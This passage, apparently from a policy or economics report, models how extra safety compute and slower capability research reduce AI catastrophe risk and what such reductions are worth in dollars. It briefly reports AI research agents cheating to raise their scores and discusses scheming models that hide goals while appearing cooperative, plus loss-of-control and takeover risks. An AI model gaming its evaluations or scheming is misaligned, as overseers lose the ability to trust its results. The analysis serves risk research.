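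Gan treats 75% as the top of the range. Gan also tests 25%, the probability that the forecasting group Samotsvety gave in 2022 for a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100, as well as 10% and 5%, which are close to the survey medians. Gan points out that an estimate should be higher if it assumes a full-speed race. Survey answers already allow for the chance that progress is slow or that governments step in. For instance, some experts in the 2026 survey expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity.

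Safety research may also address only part of the risk. IFP describes three dangers from automated AI research: new weapons that defenders can't counter in time, AI that escapes its developers' control, and a company that gains too much power. It calls them plausible but hard to evaluate with existing evidence. Research on controlling AI would do little about a company that uses obedient AI to seize power. Suppose the total risk is 10% and half of it comes from loss of control. Research that halved the chance of losing control would lower the total by only 2.5 percentage points.

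### Whether safety research is short of compute

OpenAI's safety team complained of a shortage of chips, and some safety work, such as monitoring, clearly needs a lot of them. Researchers also have to train a frontier model to find out how it responds to a new kind of training.

Compute can now also replace some of the researchers' labor. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes an experiment in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people who will have to supervise AI more capable than they are. Scores range from 0, when the stronger model does no better than its teacher, to 1, when it reaches its full ability. Two human researchers spent seven days improving four promising methods and reached 0.23. A team of Claude agents then worked for five more days and reached 0.97, using 800 agent-hours at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

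The agents worked far more hours than the two people and used very small models. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* also reports that the improvement disappeared in production.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested whether AI agents could reduce known faults in models, such as deception and flattery. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a method, trained a model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, and repeated this many times. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. But the researchers had up to eight hours to develop one idea and, unlike the agents, couldn't improve it after seeing test results.

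Both experiments suggest that agents can use compute to produce safety results, but neither needed much of it. The worked example's extra $20 billion a year would pay for more than a million projects of $18,000 each. Safety researchers are unlikely to have a million such questions ready, so a program of that size would have to spend most of its compute on much larger models or on monitoring.

The agents also need a score to improve. Anthropic concludes that automated research is already practical when a computer can grade the outcome, and that designing good tests is becoming the main bottleneck. Its agents raised their scores by cheating in ways the researchers had not anticipated. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studied how agents create tests for AI and found that people are still pivotal, especially in coming up with ideas. Current agents were also poor at locating this kind of cheating.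 If people have to design the tests and catch the cheating, tripling the compute without hiring anyone would achieve much less than tripling both compute and staff.

Answers to some of the most important safety questions can't be scored. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps make the next one safe. The plan requires a reliable estimate of the probability that the next model is scheming, meaning that it is hiding its own goals while appearing to cooperate. Nobody can check that estimate against the right answer before relying on the model. The plan also fails if the first generation is scheming, because those agents would be doing the safety research.

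Time may be the main limit on how much risk the research removes. Lifland writes that the AI Futures Project expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, even if AI speeds up safety research. If so, tripling safety compute for 18 months could reduce the risk but would leave much of it in place.

Extra compute would probably help most where researchers already have good tests but too few chips to run them. Each additional chip should then help less as the program grows, though nobody has measured how quickly the benefit falls.

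### Gan's learning equation

Gan's model makes this argument precise. It starts from the rate at which researchers learn how to make AI safer:

*y*(*s*) = ½ + ½√(*s*/*s*₀)

Here *s* is safety research's share of compute and *s*₀ is its normal share, 5% in the worked example. At the normal share, *y* is 1, and half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because companies also learn from the models they already run. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, so each added chip contributes less than the last.

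Raising the share from 5% to 15% triples the safety team's compute. The square root of 3 is 1.73, which makes *y* 1.37, so the team learns 37% more per month. If the team could make good use of only half the extra compute, it would learn 21% more.

Safety knowledge, *S*, accumulates at σ × *y* per month, where σ is the productivity of safety research. The hazard at any moment is the hazard without any safety knowledge, multiplied by e^(−*S*). Each increase of 0.69 in *S* halves the hazard.

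Gan sets σ at 0.086 a month, so a full-speed company that takes 18 months ends with *S* = 0.086 × 18, or 1.55. In the worked example, if the company keeps the new shares until it finishes, capability research also slows down and takes 19.3 months. The company then ends with *S* = 0.086 × 1.37 × 19.3, or 2.27. The difference is 0.72, and e^(−0.72) is 0.49, so the hazard at the final level of capability is about half what it would have been at full speed.

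The effect over the whole period is slightly smaller, because knowledge takes time to build up and does little to reduce the earliest risks. The cumulative hazard, *H*, is the sum of the hazard over all the months, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). At full speed *H* is 1.39, so the probability is 75%. With Gan's assumptions about when the danger arises, the program reduces *H* by 45% to 0.76, which lowers the probability to 53%.

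Most of that improvement comes from faster learning. If safety research got the same extra compute without any slowdown in capability research, the probability would be 57%. Slower capability research removes the other four percentage points by giving researchers more time before AI reaches each dangerous level.

All these results assume that the danger ends when the company reaches the final level of capability. Gan assumes this because an AI at that level, if people still control it, could help make its successors safe. If it can't, some of the risk comes later, and these figures don't include it.

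### Risk per month and risk per step

Slowing down can also make a catastrophe more likely. Every month that a company runs a model carries some risk, which economists call state risk, because the model could do harm or criminals could misuse it that month. If the risk is 1% a month, it adds up to about 10% over 10 months at the same level of capability and about 18% over 20 months.

Other risk comes from moving to a new level. A training run that might produce an uncontrollable model is as dangerous next month as today, unless researchers learn something in the meantime. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, call this transition risk, and Gan calls it step risk. A slower pace spreads this risk over more months without changing the total.

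Trammell and Aschenbrenner use state risk to argue against slowing technology down. In their simplest model, the hazard depends only on how advanced technology is. Halving the speed of progress doubles the time spent at each level, and so doubles the total hazard. Stopping altogether is worst, because even a small hazard eventually leads to catastrophe if it never goes away. In a later version (2025), they conclude that the growth rate that minimizes risk is typically positive and may easily be high.

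But they also recognize that this argument covers only changes that speed up or slow down every technology together. It doesn't apply when safety improves by itself over time and only the dangerous technology speeds up. In one of their examples, there is some chance of long-term survival if technology advances slowly enough for safety measures to stay ahead of it, but faster progress makes the total hazard infinite and catastrophe certain. Moving compute from capability research to safety research is also an uneven change, but it helps because it slows capabilities and speeds up safety.

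Gan assumes that half of the full-speed hazard is state risk and half is step risk. In the worked example, the company at first spends 12% longer at each level of capability than it would at full speed, and 4% longer near the end. If nobody learned anything from safety research, the extra time would raise the probability of catastrophe from 75% to about 76%. Slowing down therefore helps only if people learn enough in that time to make up for the longer exposure.

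### Where the productivity figure comes from

The most important number in the calculation, σ, is based on a judgment by AI Futures Project, not on data on safety research. AI Futures Project judged that the risk could fall from 75% to 40%. Gan chose the σ that would produce this fall if companies paused for 12 months at the start while safety research continued with its normal 5% of compute.

AI Futures Project gave the 40% for rules that would limit each company's risk, not for a pause. Such rules could also lead companies to choose safer designs or switch off a misbehaving model. Gan acknowledges that treating the rules as a pause is a modeling choice that makes safety research look productive. If the pause lowered the risk only to 50%, σ would be 0.060, and the worked example's hazard at the final level would be 61% of its full-speed value instead of 49%. If the pause lowered the risk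 to 30%, σ would be 0.117 and the hazard would be 38% of its full-speed value.

A σ of 0.086 means that a month of ordinary safety research removes about 8% of the remaining hazard, and a year removes nearly two thirds. That is much faster than in the Bostrom example described earlier, where safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk in a year. A tenth of Gan's productivity would give almost exactly that slower rate.

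If productivity were a tenth as high, the hazard at the final level would be only 7% lower than at full speed. The table shows the probability of catastrophe with the program at both rates, for every starting probability up to 75% that Gan tests, except 60%.

| Probability at full speed (illustrative) | With the program, at Gan's productivity | With the program, at a tenth of it |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 53% | 74% |
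| 25% | 15% | 24% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 9.6% |
| 5% | 2.8% | 4.8% |

The program removes 22 percentage points of risk in the most favorable case and 0.2 points in the least favorable, a difference of more than a hundredfold. Productivity accounts for more of that difference than the starting probability does.

At a tenth of the baseline productivity, a slowdown would raise the probability slightly, from 73.3% to 73.6%, because the longer exposure adds more risk than the extra learning time removes. Gan finds that slowing down reduces risk only when productivity is above about 16% of the baseline.

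The table holds the probability of catastrophe at full speed fixed, as would an analyst who trusted a survey's estimate of it but doubted the value of safety research. Gan instead holds the underlying danger fixed when testing lower safety research productivity. At a quarter of the productivity, a full-speed company then has a 98% chance of catastrophe, because the safety research it would have done anyway also protects it less.

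The result also depends on how much of the learning needs compute, which is the question at issue in the dispute over chips, people and ideas. If all of it needed compute, tripling the safety share would raise learning by 73%, and the program would cut the probability from 75% to 37%. If nine tenths of it needed no dedicated compute, learning would rise by only 7% and the probability would be 69%. This is still below the 74% in the table because the calculation keeps Gan's high productivity for the learning that happens anyway.

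Gan's main model also assumes that safety methods keep working as AI gets more capable, but a way of detecting lies in today's models might fail on later ones. In the main model, raising the safety share to 14.5% with compute taken from customers lowers the full-speed risk from 75% to 58%, a drop of 17 percentage points. In a variant where early knowledge has lost half its protective effect by the end, the same change lowers the risk from 87% to 77%, a drop of 10 points.

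In the main model, learning depends on safety's share of the chips, so a company with ten times as many chips learns no faster if it gives safety the same 5%. In another variant, the half of learning that uses compute also grows with the square root of the company's total compute. The full-speed risk is then 59%, and the same program lowers it to 35%.

An analyst can't determine from any of these variants how productive safety research is. That would require measuring how much a particular project lowers the hazard, and neither a published paper nor a high score on a test of flattery measures that.

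### Subtracting the spillover

Spillover brings dangerous models closer and leaves less time to learn, so an analyst has to subtract it from the program's benefit.

AI Futures Project assumed that spending 25% of compute on safety research would advance capability as much as spending another 5% on capability research. In the variants with spillover, Gan likewise counts each unit of safety compute as a fifth of a unit of capability compute. Spillover of this size would raise the probability of catastrophe with the program from 53% to about 54% in the worked example. If each unit of safety compute advanced capability as much as a unit of capability compute, the program wouldn't slow capability progress, and the probability would be 57%.

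The loss is small in the example because most of the benefit comes from learning. Spillover matters more in a program that relies on delay. Under the AI Futures Project's August minimums, capability research keeps at most 5% of compute, so spillover equal to another 5% of compute doubles its effective compute. On Gan's research clock, that would shorten the delay at the end of the 18-month path from about 15 months to about 10.

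Mislabeled work is worse than spillover because it produces no safety knowledge. If a third of the example's extra safety compute actually went to ordinary capability research, learning would rise by 26% instead of 37%, and capability research would also slow less.

Safety research could speed up capability progress overall if it led to a discovery as useful as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Dangerous capabilities would then arrive sooner, and whether the program still reduced risk would depend on how much safety knowledge came with them.

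Spillover at the one-fifth rate also shortens the delay to 1.0 month, which lowers the program's cost. An analyst who uses the shorter delay to calculate the cost must therefore use the 54% figure to calculate the benefit.

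## What a lower risk of catastrophe is worth in money

A one-percentage-point cut in the probability of a catastrophe that kills everyone is worth about $34 trillion to the people of the United States. This illustrative figure is 1% of $3,400 trillion, the total value of 340 million lives at an assumed $10 million each. It is slightly more than the country's yearly output of $31 trillion.

The $10 million is the value of a statistical life, which US agencies use to decide how much to spend on things like safer roads. Those decisions involve very small risks to a few people at a time, so applying the same number to human extinction needs some care.

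### How economists value a life

The value of a statistical life comes from what people would pay for small reductions in their risk of dying, not from what someone would pay to avoid certain death. *Valuation of Mortality Risk Attributable to Climate Change* gives an example in which 10,000 people would each pay €200 to lower their own risk of dying by 1 in 10,000. Together they would pay €2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die, so the value of a statistical life is €2 million.

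Economists estimate what a lower risk is worth by asking people in surveys what they would pay for it, or by looking at what people already accept, such as higher wages for dangerous jobs. If workers take an extra 1-in-10,000 yearly risk of death for another $1,000 a year, they value a statistical life at $10 million.

An older method values a life only by the earnings that a person would lose by dying. *Valuing reductions in the risk of death in benefit–cost analyses* points out that this leaves out the enjoyment of life, which is much of what people pay to keep. The method would also give a retired person's life almost no value.

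The official US figure rises with prices and incomes. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $9.1 million for 2012 and $14.2 million for 2025. At the 2025 value, reducing the risk by one percentage point would be worth $48 trillion. The worked example uses $10 million because it is a round number and matches most of the research on AI risk.

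Feldscher (2026), in *EPA will no longer consider health-related monetary benefits of reducing air pollution*, reports that the Environmental Protection Agency will no longer put a money value on health when it sets air pollution limits.

### The comparison with Covid

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) compares the risk from AI with the Covid pandemic, which killed about 0.3% of the people it threatened. The United States lost nearly 4% of a year's output as people stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade, so Jones suggests that giving up a similar share of output to reduce that risk could be worthwhile.

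The comparison shows that a country will accept a large economic loss when many lives are in danger, but it doesn't give a price for safety. The pandemic deaths happened despite the 4% loss of output, so they don't show how much risk the country avoided by giving up that output. Jones also acknowledges that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4% was the right amount to give up.

Jones then uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the average yearly output of $85,000 per person. A payment that large can be reasonable because it protects all of a person's remaining years, perhaps 40 or more. If the danger comes once in the next 10 to 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, at roughly 5 to 10% of income a year.

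That amount would be right only if the money removed the whole risk. Scaling up the Covid response proportionally to a 1% risk gives a much lower figure, about 13% of one year's output, or $4 trillion. The figure is lower partly because Covid mostly killed older people, who had about 14 years left to live on average.

### Jones's model

To allow for safety spending that only partly works, Jones models a person who has an income *y*, spends *x* of it on reducing the risk and consumes the rest. The danger comes once, at the end of a period of *T* years. The person chooses *x* to maximize

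u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β*V*

Here u is the benefit from consumption during the period, δ(*x*) is the probability of catastrophe, *V* is the value of the rest of the person's life, and β discounts it because it lies in the future. The best *x* is the point where the last dollar spent on safety brings as much benefit as a dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of income that goes to safety, this condition becomes

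*s*/(1 − *s*) = η × δ × *L*

*L* is the value of remaining life, measured in years of consumption. If a life is valued at $10 million and a year of consumption at $56,000, *L* is about 180. The elasticity η is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1%. With an η of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8%.

For more detailed results, Jones assumes that each extra dollar removes less risk than the one before:

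δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−α*x*)

The risk starts at δ₀, and no amount of spending can reduce it below (1 − φ)δ₀. Jones sets α by asking how much of the removable risk would disappear if the country spent a year's output on safety.

| Input | Main value | Range tested |
|---|---|---|
| Risk with no safety spending (δ₀) | 1% | 0 to 2% |
| Share of the risk that money can remove (φ) | 50% | 0 to 100% |
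| Share of the removable risk eliminated by one year's output | 50% | 0 to 99% |
| Years until the danger comes (*T*) | 10 | 5 to 20 |
| Value of a statistical life | $10 million | $5 million to $15 million |

In the main case, Jones finds that the best share of output to spend on reducing the risk is 15.8% a year for ten years, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Halving the starting risk reduces the share to 8.3%. If spending can remove only a fifth of the risk, the share is 5.9%. If the danger is five years away instead of ten, the share is slightly higher than in the main case, at 16.9%, and if it is 20 years away, the share is 10.2%.

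Jones also ran 10 million simulations with inputs drawn at random from the ranges in the table. The best share to spend averaged 8.1% and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. With the other inputs at their main values, the best share drops to zero if the risk is 0.1% instead of 1%, or if spending is a fifth as effective.

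### A problem with the model's units

These spending shares are too high for the inputs Jones chose. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but treats ten years of consumption as one. It therefore counts the safety gained from ten years of spending but only a tenth of its cost.

With the main values, spending a full year's output, or $85,000 per person, lowers the risk by 0.25 percentage points, which is half of the removable risk. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person. The first dollars remove more risk than later ones, but even those return only about 40 cents each. Jones's 15.8% a year adds up to about 1.6 years of output, far more than the resulting safety is worth.

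With the full cost included, the best amount to spend at the main values is zero. Spending becomes worthwhile once the starting risk exceeds about 2.4%. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the best share is about 8% of output a year. The case for large spending therefore holds at 5%, but not at the 1% that Jones calls conservative. The same correction applies to the shorter formula, so its 1.8% is roughly the share of one year's output to spend over the whole period, not every year.

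The correction doesn't affect the $34 trillion, which is the value of removing a percentage point of risk, however much that costs. But it makes the effectiveness of safety spending more important, and Jones has no data on that. With the main values, the worked example's $30 billion would remove about 0.0003 percentage points of risk. In the least favorable case based on Gan's model, it would remove 0.2 points. Gan's starting risk in that case is five times as high, but this explains only a small part of the difference.

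Jones's curve may understate how much small programs would reduce risk. On that curve, the first few billion dollars remove hardly more risk per dollar than the next few trillion. If some cheap, useful safety research projects are still unfunded, the first dollars could remove much more.

### How quickly extra income loses value

*The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) shows that the acceptable risk depends strongly on how fast extra income loses its value.

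Economists use a number called γ to describe how quickly extra consumption loses value. At γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, so there is no limit to how much better off people can become. At γ = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last. Jones sets the scale so that a year of life today is worth six years of consumption. On that scale, with γ = 2, doubling everyone's consumption raises yearly well-being from 6 to 6.5, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7.

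Suppose that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction for every year it runs. Society should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption, which is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. At γ = 1, that takes 40 years, by which time consumption has risen 55-fold and the total chance of extinction is about one in three. At γ = 2, society should stop after 4.5 years, when consumption has risen by 57% and the total risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, the stopping point falls to five years of consumption. A year of life is already worth more than that, so society shouldn't use the AI at all at either value of γ.

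In a second model from the same paper, society faces the risk only once, when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption would grow by 2% a year. The table shows the highest risk worth taking for each of three possible benefits.

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
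| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% |

As in Bostrom's calculation, longer lives make much larger risks acceptable, because they don't lose value in the way that extra income does.

In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner (2025) also find that the answer depends on whether well-being has an upper limit. If it does, a government acting for everyone would pay a great deal to lower the risk, and might prefer not to build the most advanced AI if some risk always remained. Without a limit, the possible gains can outweigh the risk of extinction, but the government would still pay a lot to reduce it.

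*‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. The pause lowers the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, while the economy grows by 2% instead of the 30% it would reach with AI. In most of the cases tested, the pause makes people slightly worse off, by up to about 0.4% of the value of the future. In the best case, it makes them 3.3% better off. People gain only when extra income keeps much of its value and either the discount rate is low or the pause makes the larger cut in risk. When extra income loses value quickly, people would run the AI only briefly anyway, so making it safer helps them less.

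The same reasoning lowers the estimated cost of delay in the worked example. If AI doubles output, a 1.3-month delay costs $3.3 trillion in lost income. But at γ = 2, the extra income is worth only half its dollar amount to the people who receive it, so the loss falls to about $1.6 trillion. At γ = 1, it is $2.3 trillion. For a 10% gain in output, the loss falls only from $330 billion to about $300 billion at γ = 2.

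### Whether the value holds for large risks

According to the Cato Institute, the wage studies behind the value of a statistical life cover job risks of only up to about 0.02% a year. A 1% risk is 50 times as large.

People pay less for each unit of risk they avoid when the reduction is large, because each payment leaves them with less money for everything else. The Cato Institute cites estimates by the economist James Hammitt that someone would pay $990 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk and $9,210 to avoid a risk ten times as large. The second amount is 7% less than $9,900, which is ten times the first.

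The reduction is greater for a 1% risk. Hall, Jones and Klenow (2020), in *Trading Off Consumption and COVID-19 Deaths*, estimated what people would give up to avoid a pandemic that killed 0.81% of them. Victims would lose 14.5 years of life on average, each worth six years of consumption. Simple multiplication gives 70.5% of a year's consumption. After allowing for the growing pain of each further cut in spending, the answer is 41%. At γ = 2, the correction is

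corrected share = *a*/(1 + *a*)

where *a* is the share of a year's consumption from simple multiplication.

In the worked example, $100,000 per person is about 1.8 years of consumption. If people had to pay within one year, the formula gives 64% of that year's consumption, or about $12 trillion for the whole country. If they could spread the payment over ten years, they would give up 15% of consumption each year, or about $29 trillion in total. The $34 trillion figure is therefore reasonable for a reduction in risk of one percentage point when people have many years to pay.

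This way of valuing risk reductions is much less reasonable for the largest ones in Gan's model. A program that lowered the probability of catastrophe by 22 percentage points would be worth $2.2 million per person, which is nearly everything the average American would consume in 40 years. People can't pay that much and still have something to live on. However, a high starting risk raises the amount people would be willing to pay, because money is less useful to someone who may not live to spend it. An analyst could reasonably conclude that such a program is worth a large part of what people own and earn, but shouldn't take the total of $750 trillion literally.

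### What governments pay in practice

Governments spend far less on preventing extinction than these calculations would justify. Chevalier (2025) looks at asteroid defense in *Existential AI risk*, a response to Jones's 2025 paper. In 2022 a US spacecraft deliberately hit a harmless asteroid and changed its path. Chevalier estimates that this program and related work lowered the chance of an asteroid destroying the US population by about 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years, at a cost of at most $3 billion. For 340 million people, that is about $750,000 for each expected death prevented.

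At that price, one percentage point of risk would be worth only about $2.6 trillion. But the estimate depends on a guess about how much the program reduced the risk, and Congress probably didn't set the budget by valuing each life. Most Americans also support asteroid defense. Chevalier suggests that they may see extinction as less bad than the sum of individual deaths, or may find it hard to judge how much to spend on a very unlikely event.

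Jones's models treat a 10% chance that everyone dies and the certain death of 10% of the population as equally bad, since each person faces the same risk in both cases. Jones notes that many people feel extinction is worse.

### American lives or everyone's

The $34 trillion covers only people in the United States, but an AI that could kill all Americans would probably threaten everyone else too. Valuing each of the world's 8.2 billion people at $10 million would make a one-percentage-point reduction in risk worth $820 trillion.

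Benefit calculations usually place a lower value on reducing the risk of death for people in poorer countries because they can't afford to pay as much for it. Robinson, Hammitt and O'Keeffe (2019), in *Valuing Mortality Risk Reductions in Global Benefit-Cost Analysis*, searched for direct estimates of this value in 172 countries that had been low- or middle-income at some point in the previous 20 years. They found only 26 studies, some with serious weaknesses. For most of these countries, analysts take a value from a richer country and adjust it for income.

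If the value of a life rises in proportion to income, the total value of lives worldwide is about four times the American total, because the United States produces roughly a quarter of the world's output. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth about $136 trillion. This figure measures what people could pay, and many would reject it as a measure of how much their lives matter. A government that wanted to treat all lives equally could use one value for everyone, but it would then have to explain why it doesn't do the same when it sets its foreign aid budget.

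Aid budgets show that countries will pay something to save strangers abroad. Giving foreigners' lives the weight these budgets imply would raise Jones's rough estimate of 1.8% of output to about 4%.

The example's $330 billion cost of delay covers only the United States, so an analyst who counts lives worldwide has to use a worldwide cost too.

### Children and people not yet born

Wage studies reflect the choices of working adults, who may value risk differently from children or retired people. US agencies have disagreed about whether to value children's lives more than adults'. PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth* reports that the Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued a child's life at twice an adult's, then withdrew it in February 2026. About a fifth of Americans are children, so doubling the value placed on their lives would raise the $34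 trillion to about $41 trillion.

Counting future generations could change the result much more. Jones leaves them out of the main calculation to show that people may have good reason to spend on safety even if they care only about themselves. Another version adds one future generation the same size as today's population. Each of its members counts for twice as much as the average person now, because a newborn has about twice as many years left as a 40-year-old. This triples what is at stake and raises Jones's optimal safety spending from 15.8% to 29.5% of output. With the cost corrected as described earlier, optimal spending rises from zero to about 3%.

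The same assumption would make one percentage point worth about $100 trillion. Adding more generations would raise the figure, and there is no obvious place to stop. A discount rate limits the total but makes a life in the distant future count for almost nothing, which many philosophers find hard to defend.

Putting more weight on later generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. In Jones's 2023 paper, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at γ = 2 when AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't make people live longer. If AI also halves the death rate, the extra weight raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because future generations would live longer too. That result depends on adding up everyone's well-being, so that a larger population with longer lives counts as a better outcome.

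Most of the comparison is clearer if it leaves out future generations. An analyst can then add them separately, so that readers who give them little weight can still use the result. Future generations should count in full only for extinction or another permanent loss, since people could recover from a smaller catastrophe.

### Catastrophes that kill fewer people

A catastrophe that killed 10% of Americans would kill a tenth as many as extinction, so preventing one percentage point of that risk would be worth $3.4 trillion, plus the value of the economic damage avoided. An analyst who uses a survey about disasters that kill a tenth of humanity shouldn't multiply its probabilities by $34 trillion per percentage point, which is the figure for extinction.

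The value of a statistical life does not cover a catastrophe that kills nobody, such as an AI takeover that leaves people alive but permanently powerless. One way to value such a loss is to estimate how much worse their lives would be. If everyone's consumption fell by half forever, well-being at γ = 2 would drop from 6 to 5 on Jones's scale, a loss of one sixth. Reducing that risk by one percentage point would be worth about $5.7 trillion, but this figure includes only lost income. Someone who thinks that losing all political freedom is half as bad as death would value the same reduction at $17 trillion.

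Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare costs of catastrophes*, convert deaths into an equivalent fall in consumption, which lets an analyst compare disasters that kill people with those that mainly damage the economy. Deaths usually count for more than economic damage, because death takes away everything a person has and not just some of their income. Martin and Pindyck estimate that avoiding major pandemics would be worth at least 10% of yearly consumption.

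AI could also cause harm on the scale of an industrial accident. Suppose that an AI-run chemical plant killed 1,000 people and caused $20 billion of damage. At $10 million a life, the deaths would add $10 billion, for a total of $30 billion. Lowering the chance of one such accident by one percentage point would be worth $300 million, about a hundred-thousandth of the value of the same reduction in extinction risk.

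Accidents of this size can happen more than once, so the analyst needs to estimate how many the program would prevent. Preventing one accident a year for ten years would be worth $300 billion before discounting. The risk of these accidents is easier to estimate than the risk of extinction, because companies and regulators can learn from earlier accidents and near misses.

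## Taking the compute from customers or from capability research

The worked example takes its extra safety compute from capability research, but companies could take the same amount from customers instead. Taking it from customers would reduce their services immediately, while taking it from capability research would delay better models. In Gan's model, taking it from capability research costs the economy less only if customers would get less than 63.5% of all compute once companies reach the end of the 18-month path and AI outperforms top human experts.

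The main public proposals would take the compute from capability research. AI Futures Project's August minimums would even increase the share that goes to customers, and Amodei's call for slower capability gains also suggests taking compute from capability research.

### What each source costs

Gan imagines a regulator who wants to make a catastrophe as unlikely as possible within two limits. No capability may arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company. Customers may lose no more than a fixed amount of services, which Gan calls the service budget. In the main case, this budget is 11.5% of what they would have received over the 18 months, or about two months of average service.

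The value of these services again grows with the square root of customers' compute, but it is now also multiplied by the quality of the models, which rises tenfold along the path. Taking ten percentage points of compute from customers reduces the value of their services by about 12% for as long as the cut lasts, but does not delay the rise in model quality.

If the compute comes from capability research, customers keep theirs but wait longer for better models, and they may also wait longer for more compute. Gan assumes that a company with a finished frontier no longer needs capability research, which frees half of its chips. If customers can use all of the freed chips, their share of the company's chips rises from 45% to 95%, and a delay postpones that increase. If they can't use any, their share stays at 45% and the delay postpones only the better models.

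Anthropic's stock-market filing offers some support for both cases. In it, the company describes more demand than it can meet, which suggests that customers would use the freed chips. But the company also warns that it could end up with infrastructure poorly suited to its needs, as might happen with chips installed for training.

Slowing capability research also gives safety researchers more time, so in Gan's main case, taking a percentage point of compute from capability research reduces the cumulative hazard 25% more than taking a point from customers.

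The table applies Gan's equations to the shift of ten percentage points in the worked example, starting from a 75% probability of catastrophe. The calculation assumes that the new shares last until the frontier is finished.

| Source of the compute | Customers' share afterward | Probability of catastrophe (illustrative) | Delay | Services lost, in months of average service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
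| Customers | 45% or 95% | 57% | None | 2.1 |
| Capability research | 45% | 53% | 1.3 months | 2.3 |
| Capability research | 95% | 53% | 1.3 months | 4.2 |

If customers stay at 45% of compute afterward, taking the compute from research gives up about 7% more in services than taking it from customers, but removes about 17% more hazard, so it is the slightly better option. If customers would get 95% afterward, taking it from research gives up twice as much in services and still removes only about 17% more hazard, so taking it from customers is better.

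### Where the 63.5% comes from

The comparison depends on how much customers' services would improve at the moment the frontier is finished. With the square-root assumption, the improvement is

√(*c*/*i*) − 1

where *i* is customers' share of compute just before that moment and *c* is their share just after it. Gan calculates this for a company that has already spent the whole service budget on safety research. Safety then has 14.8% of compute and customers have 35.2%. Finishing would improve their services by 64% if they got 95% of compute, but by only 13% if they got 45%.

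Capability research is the cheaper source when the improvement is below 34%. Setting √(*c*/0.352) equal to 1.34 gives *c* = 63.5%.

This threshold applies to the next small amount of compute, so it depends on how much customers have already given up, because each further cut hurts them more. With a service budget of 2.3%, Gan's formula gives a threshold of about 54%. At a budget of 30.2%, the threshold reaches 95%, the most that customers could ever get. Beyond that budget, taking compute from research does less economic harm than taking it from customers, however much compute customers could use.

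Other assumptions can also reverse the answer.

| Assumption changed | Threshold |
|---|---|
| None (main case) | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 65% of compute instead of 50% | 97% |
| Capability research starts with 35% | 47% |
| Compute elasticity of research is 0.3 instead of 0.5 | 98% |
| Compute elasticity of research is 1 | 41% |
| Nine tenths of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, instead of half | 116% |
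| Safety research is a tenth as productive | 38% |
| Customers' benefit grows with the fourth root of services instead of the square root | 240% |

A company that uses most of its compute for capability research loses little research speed when it moves one percentage point of its compute to safety, so a high research share favors taking the compute from research. So does a low elasticity of research speed with respect to compute. If AI agents take over research and push that elasticity toward one, taking the compute from customers becomes the better option. When safety researchers learn mostly without dedicated compute, extra time helps them more than extra chips do, which also favors slowing capability research.

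The length of the path and the starting probability of catastrophe barely change the threshold. It stays at about 61% whether the path takes nine months or 36, and it is 63.5% if the starting probability is 5%.

At the main budget, taking compute from capability research always costs less than taking it from customers once research has more than 64% of compute. Gan puts Anthropic above that level, based on the 73% limit for the first half of 2026, and concludes that its extra safety compute should come from capability research. But that limit includes free users, and the 2025 limit was just below 64%. OpenAI's research share was even lower, so the better source may differ between companies.

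Anthropic also calls itself "first and foremost a research lab" in its filing. Gan infers that the company sells less compute than customers would buy, and so values research compute above the revenue it gives up. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of competitors, which benefits the company more than society. A regulator would therefore have more reason than Anthropic to cut the share of compute that goes to research.

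The assumption about customers' benefit matters most, and the evidence Gan cites doesn't support the main case. The square root used in that case implies a price elasticity of 2, well above the short-run estimates for tokens. An elasticity of 1.1 would raise the threshold to nearly 60,000%, so the compute should always come from capability research. Customers may respond more strongly to prices over several years, which would lower the threshold.

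Gan also warns against a modeling mistake that makes delay appear to have no economic cost. Suppose a slowed company can give customers 93% of its compute, but their share returns to 45% at every company once the frontier is finished. Customers then gain from the delay, and the best rule found cuts capability research to 2% and the probability of catastrophe to 39%. They gain only because the model assumes that a finished company withholds usable chips from its customers.

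### Spending the safety compute early

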